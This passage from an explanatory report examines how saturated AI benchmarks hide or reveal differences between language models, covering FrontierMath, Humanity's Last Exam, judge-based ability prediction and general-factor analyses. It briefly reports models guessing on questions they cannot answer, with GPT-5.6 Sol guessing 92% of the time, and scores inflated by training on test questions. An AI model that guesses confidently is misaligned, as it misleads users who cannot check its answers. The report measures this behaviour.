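Retests are most useful for determining whether high scores come from exposure to the questions or from mastery. If one of two tied models scores eight points lower on well-matched new questions and the other scores the same as before, the first model's original score was inflated. If neither score drops, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the tie, though heavy practice still could. Asking the same questions repeatedly and in different words then shows how complete the mastery is.

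None of this helps to decide whether the test is too easy to separate the models or the models are equally capable. Take the two models of ability 1 and 2 that score 98.2% and 99.3% on easy items. On 500 unseen items of the same difficulty, they would again be expected to score 98.2% and 99.3%. Two equally able models would also tie again. A perfectly matched retest is as difficult as the original test, so it also can't measure ability above that level.

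The team tried to match the new CIFAR-10 images to the old ones but accidentally made a slightly harder test, which was more informative about the top models. Two of these models scored 98.4% and 97.1% on the old images and 95.5% and 93.0% on the new ones, so the gap between them grew from 1.3 points to 2.5.

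## What happens when tied models face harder problems

When models tie on a test, researchers can deliberately give them harder problems in the same field, rather than making a harder test by accident, as happened with CIFAR-10. If one model then scores clearly higher, the tie probably hid a difference. If the models tie again on enough problems of suitable difficulty, they are probably about equal at that kind of problem, though perhaps not at others.

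A test can also be too hard to separate two models. An item's information is a²P(1−P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that a model solves it, so it is the same when P is 2% as when it is 98%. Problems that neither model can solve therefore separate them no better than problems that both solve easily.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when GSM8K and MATH were no longer separating the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and all the problems were new and unpublished. Epoch AI tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems, although top models scored over 90% on GSM8K and MATH. With all six scores near zero, FrontierMath did not separate the leading models either.

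As models improved, Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports a best score of about 5% at launch. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 private problems, and 0% for most other leading models. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

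Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. On the corrected version, QbitAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its release.

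The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The score depends only on the final answer, so it can't reflect this difference.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* suggests otherwise for an earlier model, reporting that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Astra, a later model, could still have had an advantage, but it missed only one problem, so it solved all, or all but one, of the problems OpenAI could not see.

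### How long Tier 4 separated the leading models

Tier 4 could separate the leading models for less than 12 of those 14 months. A paired test needs at least six disagreements to detect a difference, but at launch, a model that had solved three problems and a model that had solved none disagreed on only three. GPT-5 Pro's six solutions just reached that number, and only against a model that had solved nothing. Luck also mattered a good deal at this stage. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

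By September 2026 the problem was at the other end. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 remaining problems, of which two are public. Astra's 97.6% therefore matches 40 of the 41 private ones. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, relays OpenAI's own table, which gives 87.8% (36 problems) for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% (30 problems) for Claude Opus 5. (QbitAI's 90.2% for Fable 5 would be one problem more.)

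Astra made one mistake and Fable 5.1 made five, a ten-point gap that isn't statistically significant. If Fable 5.1 also missed the problem Astra missed, the models disagree on four problems, and chance would produce a result this one-sided 12.5% of the time. If it didn't, they disagree on six, split five to one, and the figure is 22%. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant however their mistakes overlap.

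Even in the middle of its range, a test with 48 problems can separate two models in an unpaired comparison only if their scores are about 20 points apart. Tier 4 was therefore much better at showing progress from one generation of models to the next, where the gaps were that large, than at ranking competing models released in the same month.

In its announcement, Epoch AI also used its own criterion for saturation, counting a problem as solved if any model had solved it at least once. Every problem could therefore count as solved even though Astra missed one. Tier 4 also meets Akhtar and colleagues' definition, because its two best models have statistically indistinguishable scores close to the ceiling.

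### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a harder test, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked those he considered significant and difficult. A model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

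Epoch AI tested five models. Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. The two Fable models had also tied on Tier 4, but this second tie is hardly evidence that they are equal, because GPT-5.5 and Sol also solved none. Astra's two solutions are too few to distinguish it from the others by the usual test.

Additional attempts show that Astra's successes were not luck. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, it solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets it solved three more problems, though less reliably (two of them once in three attempts each, and the third twice in four). The other four models each tried the first two problems only once and failed both. These results make a real difference between Astra and the other models more likely, but the evidence still comes from only two problems.

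A zero on this test is also hard to interpret, because a model might find a proof but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a result that Lean's library lacked. All the failed attempts in the benchmark run ended when the budget ran out.

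Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Later models may have those proofs in their training data. Epoch AI deals with this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but these are probably the easier ones, so the remaining list would be even harder.

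### Where gaps reappear and where they don't

Scores on an easier and a harder test are best compared when the same evaluator runs both, because the set-up can affect a score more than the model does. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the ARC series of puzzle tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software.

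The table sets out four pairs of models that were close on one test and the size of the gap on another.

| Models | First test | Gap, in points | Second test | Gap, in points | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | MMLU | 1 | MMLU-Pro | 9 | Same for both |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0 | FrontierMath Erdős | 0 | OpenAI, then Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index | 0 | Coding Agent Index | 2 | Artificial Analysis |
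| Overall leader and best open-weight model | Intelligence Index, v4.3 | 3 | Intelligence Index, v5 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |

Only the first two pairs started from a saturated test. The GPT-4 models are old, but they are the clearest example of a gap reappearing. The Fable models stayed tied only because the second test was too hard for both.

Astra and Sol tied at 61 on a broad index that was far from saturated, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They also had similar scores on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. But Astra led by a wide margin on other tests, scoring 97.6% on Tier 4 to Sol's 83.0%. In OpenAI's own tests, Vellum reports, Astra completed 63.9% of a set of database migration tasks and Sol 42.7%. The tied average did not show these differences, as was also the case for Yi-Large and Claude 3 Sonnet on MMLU-Pro.

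Epoch AI found a similar pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

The last row of the table shows the largest change, which could be explained in the most ways. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) grew from three points to twelve. The new version contains harder tests, so it has more room to show a difference. But 60% of it now rests on private questions or hidden answers, which would lower the scores of any model that had trained on public ones.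 It also gives more weight to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and open-weight models may be worse at these. The change in the total score isn't enough to separate these effects.

Harder problems don't affect every open-weight model equally, as one private coding test shows. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a solution scores zero if it fails any essential check. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 132 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to four points, so the three models are tied. A ceiling can't explain the tie, because all three fail about three-quarters of the tasks. They may well have similar ability at this kind of coding, but the tie clearly doesn't extend to everything else,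 since they score 32, 50 and 46 respectively on the index as a whole.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Many hard tests consist of questions that the models available at the time could not answer. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known example. Contributors submitted each question to several leading models before any person reviewed it. Every model had to get a free-form question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

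The main objection is that this kind of filter can create a gap between two equal models. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, and models A and B can each answer 600 of them, including 450 that both can answer. The test's makers keep only the 400 questions that A fails. A then scores 0%, while B answers 150 of them and scores 37.5%. If the makers had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed. Filtering with both models would give both a score of 0% and hide any difference between them.

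The filter also affects what the test measures. Every model may fail a question because hardly anyone has written down the answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. A model can get this right because its training data included the right anatomy paper, while a model that reasons better may get it wrong. With enough such questions, a gap between two models may reflect a difference in specialist knowledge rather than general ability.

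The exam's makers accept part of this. They write that the low scores at launch were partly by design, and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions but not, by itself, general intelligence. They justify the filter by saying that existing tests had become too easy, and that questions every model can already answer would not help measure further progress.

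That is a good defence of the exam as a measure of later models. None of the leading models of late 2026 took part in the filtering, so the direct effect in the example with A and B no longer applies to them. An indirect effect may remain, because newer models can have the same weaknesses as older ones by the same developer. The point about specialist knowledge still fully applies. Artificial Analysis has responded to it in part by replacing the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

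A model's rank can differ widely from one hard test to another. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra comes first on Tier 4 in OpenAI's announcement and last on Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests differ in subject and in how their makers chose the questions, and either difference could explain the gap. Either result alone would give the wrong idea of how Astra compares with its rivals on hard questions in general.

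FrontierMath Erdős has a selection effect too, although nobody tested the problems on a chosen set of models. Bloom picked from the problems that were still open after many people had spent months using AI to try to solve problems on the list. Any that the models of early 2026 could solve easily had probably already been solved, which helps to explain the zeros.

### Looking at how models solve easy problems

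Writing harder problems takes a long time, and models may saturate those as well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) asks whether a model's correct solutions to easy problems can be used to predict how it will do on hard ones. A teacher can often tell a good mathematician from a mediocre one by reading their solutions to a school problem, even when both are correct.

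In a retrospective experiment, the researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for the next. They took items from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks and counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The remaining items formed the hard set. They used item response theory to measure every model's ability, θ, on the hard set, then tried to predict the new models' abilities without using any hard-set results.

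The best method used a language model as a judge:

1. The judge, one of the strongest reference models, reads two correct solutions to the same saturated item, one from a new model and one from a reference model. It says which came from the more capable model, and does so again with the order reversed.
2. The researchers turn the number of wins, w, out of n comparisons into log odds: ℓ = ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)).
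3. They compare reference models with one another, where the true abilities are known, to find how strongly the judge responds to a difference in ability. This gives a sensitivity, k.
4. The new model's estimated ability is the reference model's ability plus ℓ/k. The final prediction is a weighted average over all the reference models and benchmarks.

For example, suppose k is 1 and the judge prefers the new model to a reference model of ability 1 in 73 of 100 comparisons. Then ℓ is ln(74/28), or 0.97, and the new model's estimated ability is about 2.

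Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. The baseline, which gives every new model the average ability of the reference models, had an error of 1.37. The judge was typically off by about 0.5 units of ability, and the baseline by about 1.2. Three other methods were less accurate than the judge. A regression on surface features such as length and hedging words had an error of 0.86. A judge that rated one solution at a time had an error of 1.01, as did a method based on text embeddings, which turn each solution into a list of numbers.

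The baseline is easy to beat because models improve, so the average of last year's models is nearly always too low. A method that detected only that new solutions look better than old ones would also beat it. A tougher baseline uses the new models' own average ability as the guess for each of them. That average can't be known in advance, but the comparison shows how much of the judge's success comes from telling the new models apart. The values in the last column of the table are approximate and were calculated from the published overall ability estimates.

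| Mean squared error | Baseline | Judge | New models' own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Science, early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Coding, late 2025 | 2.65 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Coding, early 2026 | 1.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cybersecurity, late 2025 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
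| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The judge clearly beats this guess only for coding in late 2025, when the new models were far from tied, with abilities ranging from about −0.9 to 1.1. Elsewhere, most of its advantage over the baseline could come from placing a whole generation at about the right level. The judge may still rank models of the same generation well, since predictions that are all too low by the same amount can be in the right order. But the main result, an error about five times smaller, is little evidence of whether the method could break a tie between two models released in the same month.

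The number of models is also small. Each row of the table uses eight new models and seven or eight reference models, and the same new models appear in all four fields. When the researchers repeated the experiment for earlier periods in science and mathematics, the judge did not beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

The method failed most badly in early 2025 on the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models without this ability and 6.20 for five with it. The judge placed the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. If a = 1, an error of 2.5 units is the difference between solving half of a set of problems and solving 92% of them. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the mean squared error only to 3.37. Evaluators most need warning of a jump in abilities when a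 new type of model appears, but this method would have falsely reassured them.

The judge may also be responding to style. It compares new models only with older ones, so it could do well by recognising the habits of a newer generation without assessing the quality of the work. In one published example, the judge preferred a 2,141-character solution to a 722-character one because the longer one contained a fuller derivation. The judge missed a mistake in that derivation, whichever solution came first.

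Some evidence counts against this explanation. Length and word choice alone predicted ability much less well than the judge did, and excluding cases where a model judged its own work made no difference. But a language model can detect habits that a list of simple features leaves out. Giving the judge more solutions to read sometimes made its predictions worse, as would happen if it had a consistent bias. Comparing the new models with one another, which the method never does, would be a better check.

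Items that every model solved contained less information. When an item counted as saturated only if all 16 reference and new models in a period solved it, the judge's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science, the judge did slightly worse than the baseline. In coding, its error was still only 19% of the baseline's, perhaps because two agents can reach the same working program in very different ways.

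### Cost, speed and logs

Evaluators can still measure how much a correct answer costs and how long it takes. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost, time and number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task for GPQA Diamond, a saturated test. A model that solves every task can't raise its score, but it can still improve on these measures by using less money, less time or fewer tokens.

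In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same on the Coding Agent Index, and Astra cost less than half as much per task. That price difference could matter more to someone choosing between them than a point or two of accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of ability because companies set their own prices. Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, yet cost about the same to run because OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for it. Token counts don't depend on prices, but they are hard to compare between models of different sizes because a larger model does more computation per token.

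Logs of an agent's reasoning, commands and results can show whether it solved a task directly, made many false starts or looked up the answer, and how far it got on tasks it failed. How useful a log is depends on the task. In the experiment with judges, hiding the agents' use of tools raised the error on cybersecurity tasks from 0.20 to 0.79 but did not change the error on coding tasks. Developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, but on coding tasks with the reasoning hidden, the judge still predicted the abilities of all six closed models better than the baseline did.

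## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same on Artificial Analysis' broad index, but Astra did much better on research mathematics. How well such a tie predicts performance on other tests depends on how closely scores on different tests are related. If one general ability largely determined how well a model does on every test, two models with equal averages should be about equal on other tests too. Equal averages would be a poor guide to any new task if the tests measured mostly unrelated skills.

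Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explains the pattern.

### How researchers look for a general factor

To test for a general ability, researchers first calculate the correlation between models' scores on each pair of tests, a number from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the models that score high on one test also score high on the other, and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

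Principal component analysis condenses many correlations into a few numbers. Researchers first put all the tests on the same scale, so that each has the same spread. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. If there are K tests and each pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

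share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in their standardized scores. If the four tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 25%, the lowest possible share for four tests.

Factor analysis separates the variation in scores that each test shares with the others from the variation specific to that test, which comes from things like luck and narrow skills. It then looks for the dimensions behind the shared variation. The dimension that accounts for most of the correlation is the general factor. Some researchers report the general factor's percentage of all the variation, and others report its percentage of the shared variation only, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

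### The results for language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed a public leaderboard of mostly small models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five main tests.

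| | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting each reasoning setting separately) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the figure is higher for language models. Many AI tests have hundreds of questions, which reduces the noise in the scores, and models don't get tired. The 12 tests in their study were also more alike than those in a good human intelligence test. None involved pictures, and nine consisted of MMLU questions.

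Near-copies of the same model could also inflate the correlations. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of the leaderboard's 3,862 entries to get a sample of reasonably distinct models. Ceilings were not much of a problem in this sample, because average scores on the 12 tests ranged from 18% to 74%.

One factor was not enough to describe the data. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only after they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed for extra similarity between a few pairs of tests.

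### A summary or a cause

A first component summarises a set of scores, but it need not correspond to anything inside the models. Decathletes who sprint well also tend to do well at the long jump, because the two events use many of the same muscles. A statistician could calculate a first component from their results and call it athleticism, but no single organ would correspond to it.

Krakauer separates the correlation between test scores from the theory that a single mental capacity produces it. Psychologists agree on the correlation but not on the theory. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of these abilities. Others think that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

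Language models' scores may also correlate because developers train them on much the same text from the internet, and because a developer with more money can improve a model at everything at once. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a dominant factor in leaderboard results for 19 language and reasoning tasks. Model size alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in this factor, which Kearns considers mostly a stand-in for size.

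The reason the scores correlate matters for predicting how models will do on tasks outside the tests. If a single capacity produced the scores, two models with the same amount of it should do equally well on any task that depends on it. If the correlations came from overlapping skills, two models with equal total scores should match on tasks similar to the tests but might differ widely on others.

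Haznitrama and colleagues' study has a possible example. Its ten standard benchmarks all correlated strongly with the general factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. The team also gave ten models puzzles adapted from neuropsychology. In one set, the model must choose the picture that completes the pattern in a three-by-three grid. People solve about 81% of these. In the published results, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% and GPT-5 solved 28%, although GPT-5 did better on most of the other puzzles.

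Scores on the picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result can't show that the puzzles measure something separate. The combined score on all the neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the same average. The models also did much better on text than on pictures, so poor vision may explain some of the failures.

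### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to treating any test score as a measure of intelligence. According to Krakauer's summary, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a benchmark score measures skill, and that a developer can give a model skill through enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. By this argument, a general factor could show only that developers have trained models to be skilled in many areas at once.

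Ilić and Gignac take the objection seriously. They call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid the word "intelligence", and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning learned expertise. (Krakauer describes them as having decided in favour of achievement.)

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving such a system a set of intelligence tests that experts had written specially. In the easier version, its programmers could add data and methods after seeing what kind of test it was. In the harder version, the system would have to use only what it already had.

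Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet Detterman's harder standard, since developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. That seems generous, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress on MMLU for a given amount of computing came from training on that kind of question, which is close to what Detterman's easier version allows.

Capability parity is a claim about performance, so assessing it does not require deciding whether models are intelligent. Someone who needs a contract checked has little reason to care whether the model reasons about it or has seen a million contracts. But parity also covers untested tasks, and Chollet's argument matters for those because skill gained through practice may not transfer to them.

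### Old and new models in one sample

In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Among children of the same age, the correlation mostly disappears. Mixing old and new language models in one sample makes benchmark scores correlate in the same way, since newer models are better at almost everything.

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only each model's distance above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, with the lowest share on GSM8K and the highest on GPQA Diamond. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five tests were still positive, averaging 0.71, so most of the general factor did not come from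 the passage of time.

Zhu made a similar adjustment to data from July 2026. The first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change was wide, from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about five. When Zhu used only one setting for each model, the share fell by 24 points, from 90%.

Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress. Newer models have better data and training methods, and a general factor should include any general improvement that results. The unadjusted share is therefore reasonable for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, but the adjusted share is a better guide for two models released in the same month.

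### How a narrow range weakens correlations

Saturation has the opposite effect. The correlation between two tests weakens when the models in the sample differ little on one of them, which statisticians call range restriction. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it is a much weaker guide to who is better among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

Let r be the original correlation between two tests, and let u be the new spread of scores on one of them as a fraction of the old spread. The new correlation is:

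r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula follows from a linear relationship between scores on the two tests. If both tests start with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score on the second test rises by r for each point on the first, and individual models scatter around this line with a variance of 1 − r². When the standard deviation on the first test shrinks to u, the variance on the second test is r²u² from the line plus the same 1 − r² from the scatter. The correlation is the standard deviation due to the line, ru, divided by the total standard deviation on the second test.

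For two tests with an original correlation of 0.8:

| Spread compared with the original | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |

The two tests measure what they did before, but someone who saw only the correlation of 0.37 at a spread of 0.3 could easily conclude that they measure different abilities from each other.

A ceiling narrows the range of scores by compressing those of models with different abilities into the last few points. It also reduces some of the scatter, which the formula treats as constant, so the table is only a rough guide to the effect of saturation.

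Selecting only the leading models also narrows the range of scores, even on a test that is far from saturated. Suppose general ability accounts for 75% of the variance in scores among all models, and its standard deviation among the leading models is only 0.3 times as large. Its contribution to the variance falls from 0.75 to about 0.07 (0.75 × 0.3²), while the other 0.25 stays the same. General ability would then account for only 21% of the variance among the leading models. Most of the differences between their scores would come from specialised skills and luck, although general ability matters just as much for doing the task.

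An ability in which all the models are equal has no effect on the correlations between benchmark scores. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that a collection of benchmarks can miss an ability either because no benchmark tests it or because the models vary too little in it.

Researchers can also find different numbers of factors without making a mistake, because the number depends partly on how they space the scores near the ends of the scale. Kearns's dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in the raw scores. Kearns then converted the scores much as item response theory turns scores into abilities, which stretches the differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The same data produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 37%. When Zhu tried a similar conversion on the Artificial Analysis scores, the first factor's share instead rose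 to 91.8%.

### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models rose and then fell, citing separate analyses of four periods that use MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
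| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes this to specialisation. Until early 2024, developers mostly used the same method, building larger models and training them on more data, and their models improved at everything together. Then some developers began to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 to reason at length, which helped more with mathematics than with recalling facts. Others specialised in code or changed the design of their models.

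The 64% figure is almost no evidence of a general ability because it comes from only four models. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because four points can vary in at most three dimensions. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test and calls the result descriptive.

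Saturation could also explain the decline, because the leading models were near the ceilings of these tests by late 2024. Krakauer writes that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis, but does not test whether saturation caused the fall. Under the range restriction formula, a correlation of 0.90 drops to 0.73 if the spread of scores shrinks to about half its original size, and to 0.43 if it shrinks to a little under a quarter. Scores on tests close to their ceilings could plausibly shrink in spread that much.

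The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, which was not yet saturated, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, because a period of a few months is too short for much of a trend over time. But the average score rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, and the other four tests were the older ones, so range restriction may have contributed here too. The samples are also small. For a single pair of tests, a drop in correlation from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error.

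Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-test data and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

The arithmetic makes the average correlation negative whatever the models are like. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so once that component is removed, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model above zero on one test must then be below zero on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4.

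After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer interprets the first pair as hard reasoning and the second as carrying out routine steps. These groupings are evidence for some specialisation, although they come from only 19 models.

Specialisation and saturation may both have contributed, and Krakauer's data cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require many models from the same few months and tests hard enough to spread out their scores. Zhu's data come closer, with a larger sample and newer tests. The average correlation between those tests in July 2026 was 0.79, so a strong general factor was still present in a sample with a wide range of models. This does not establish whether the factor is as strong among the leading models alone.

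The choice of sample can even reverse the apparent trend. When Krakauer pooled all the models up to each date, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance in the four tests, ending at 93%, because the large gap between early and late models outweighed all other differences.

### What one number leaves out

Zhu tested how well one number predicts benchmark scores by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks for an AI agent, such as operating a computer through typed commands. For these four, a simple average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variance in scores. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant with the methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted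 less well, the average did better than the three factors.

An average that accounts for 77% of the variance is very useful for sorting strong models from weak ones but much less useful for interpreting a tie. The typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations, so two models with identical averages would still differ on the hidden benchmark by nearly half as much as two models picked at random.

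Some of these differences follow a pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis by Burnham in which two components explained most of the variance in benchmark scores. The first was close to overall capability. The second was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern, since they scored nearly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable led in software engineering and Astra in mathematics.

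Finer patterns are less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to individual tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and only the first two components reappeared in different subsets of models. The second component separated models specialised for code from general-purpose ones.

A composite score can also hide how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing carries no penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience partly to measure such guessing. The test asks factual questions on a wide range of subjects and records how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it does not get right. In the first results, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

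In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly and GPT-6 Astra on 51%, both at maximum reasoning effort. The two models tied on the overall index. If each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, Sol would give about 37 wrong answers and decline to answer about 3 times, while Astra would give about 20 wrong answers and decline about 20 times. For someone who cannot check the answers, this difference could matter more than anything else in the index.

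To decline at the right moments, a model needs some way to tell what it knows, so guessing less can reflect ability as well as habit. A developer can train a model to decline more often, but Artificial Analysis notes that Astra's lower rate of guessing did not come with lower accuracy.

Adding the guessing rate to the index helps only a little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a weight of 5% in the current version and gives accuracy on the same questions 10%. A 41-point difference in guessing therefore changes the total by about two points, which a slightly better result on a coding test would cancel.

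## Joining easy and hard tests on one scale

When scores on the tests in an average approach their maximum, so does the average. Evaluators then swap in harder tests, which changes what a given average means. Exam boards address this problem through linking, which uses the results of people who took both an old and a new test to put the two tests on one ability scale. They can keep using that scale when they replace a test.

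### Three models and two tests

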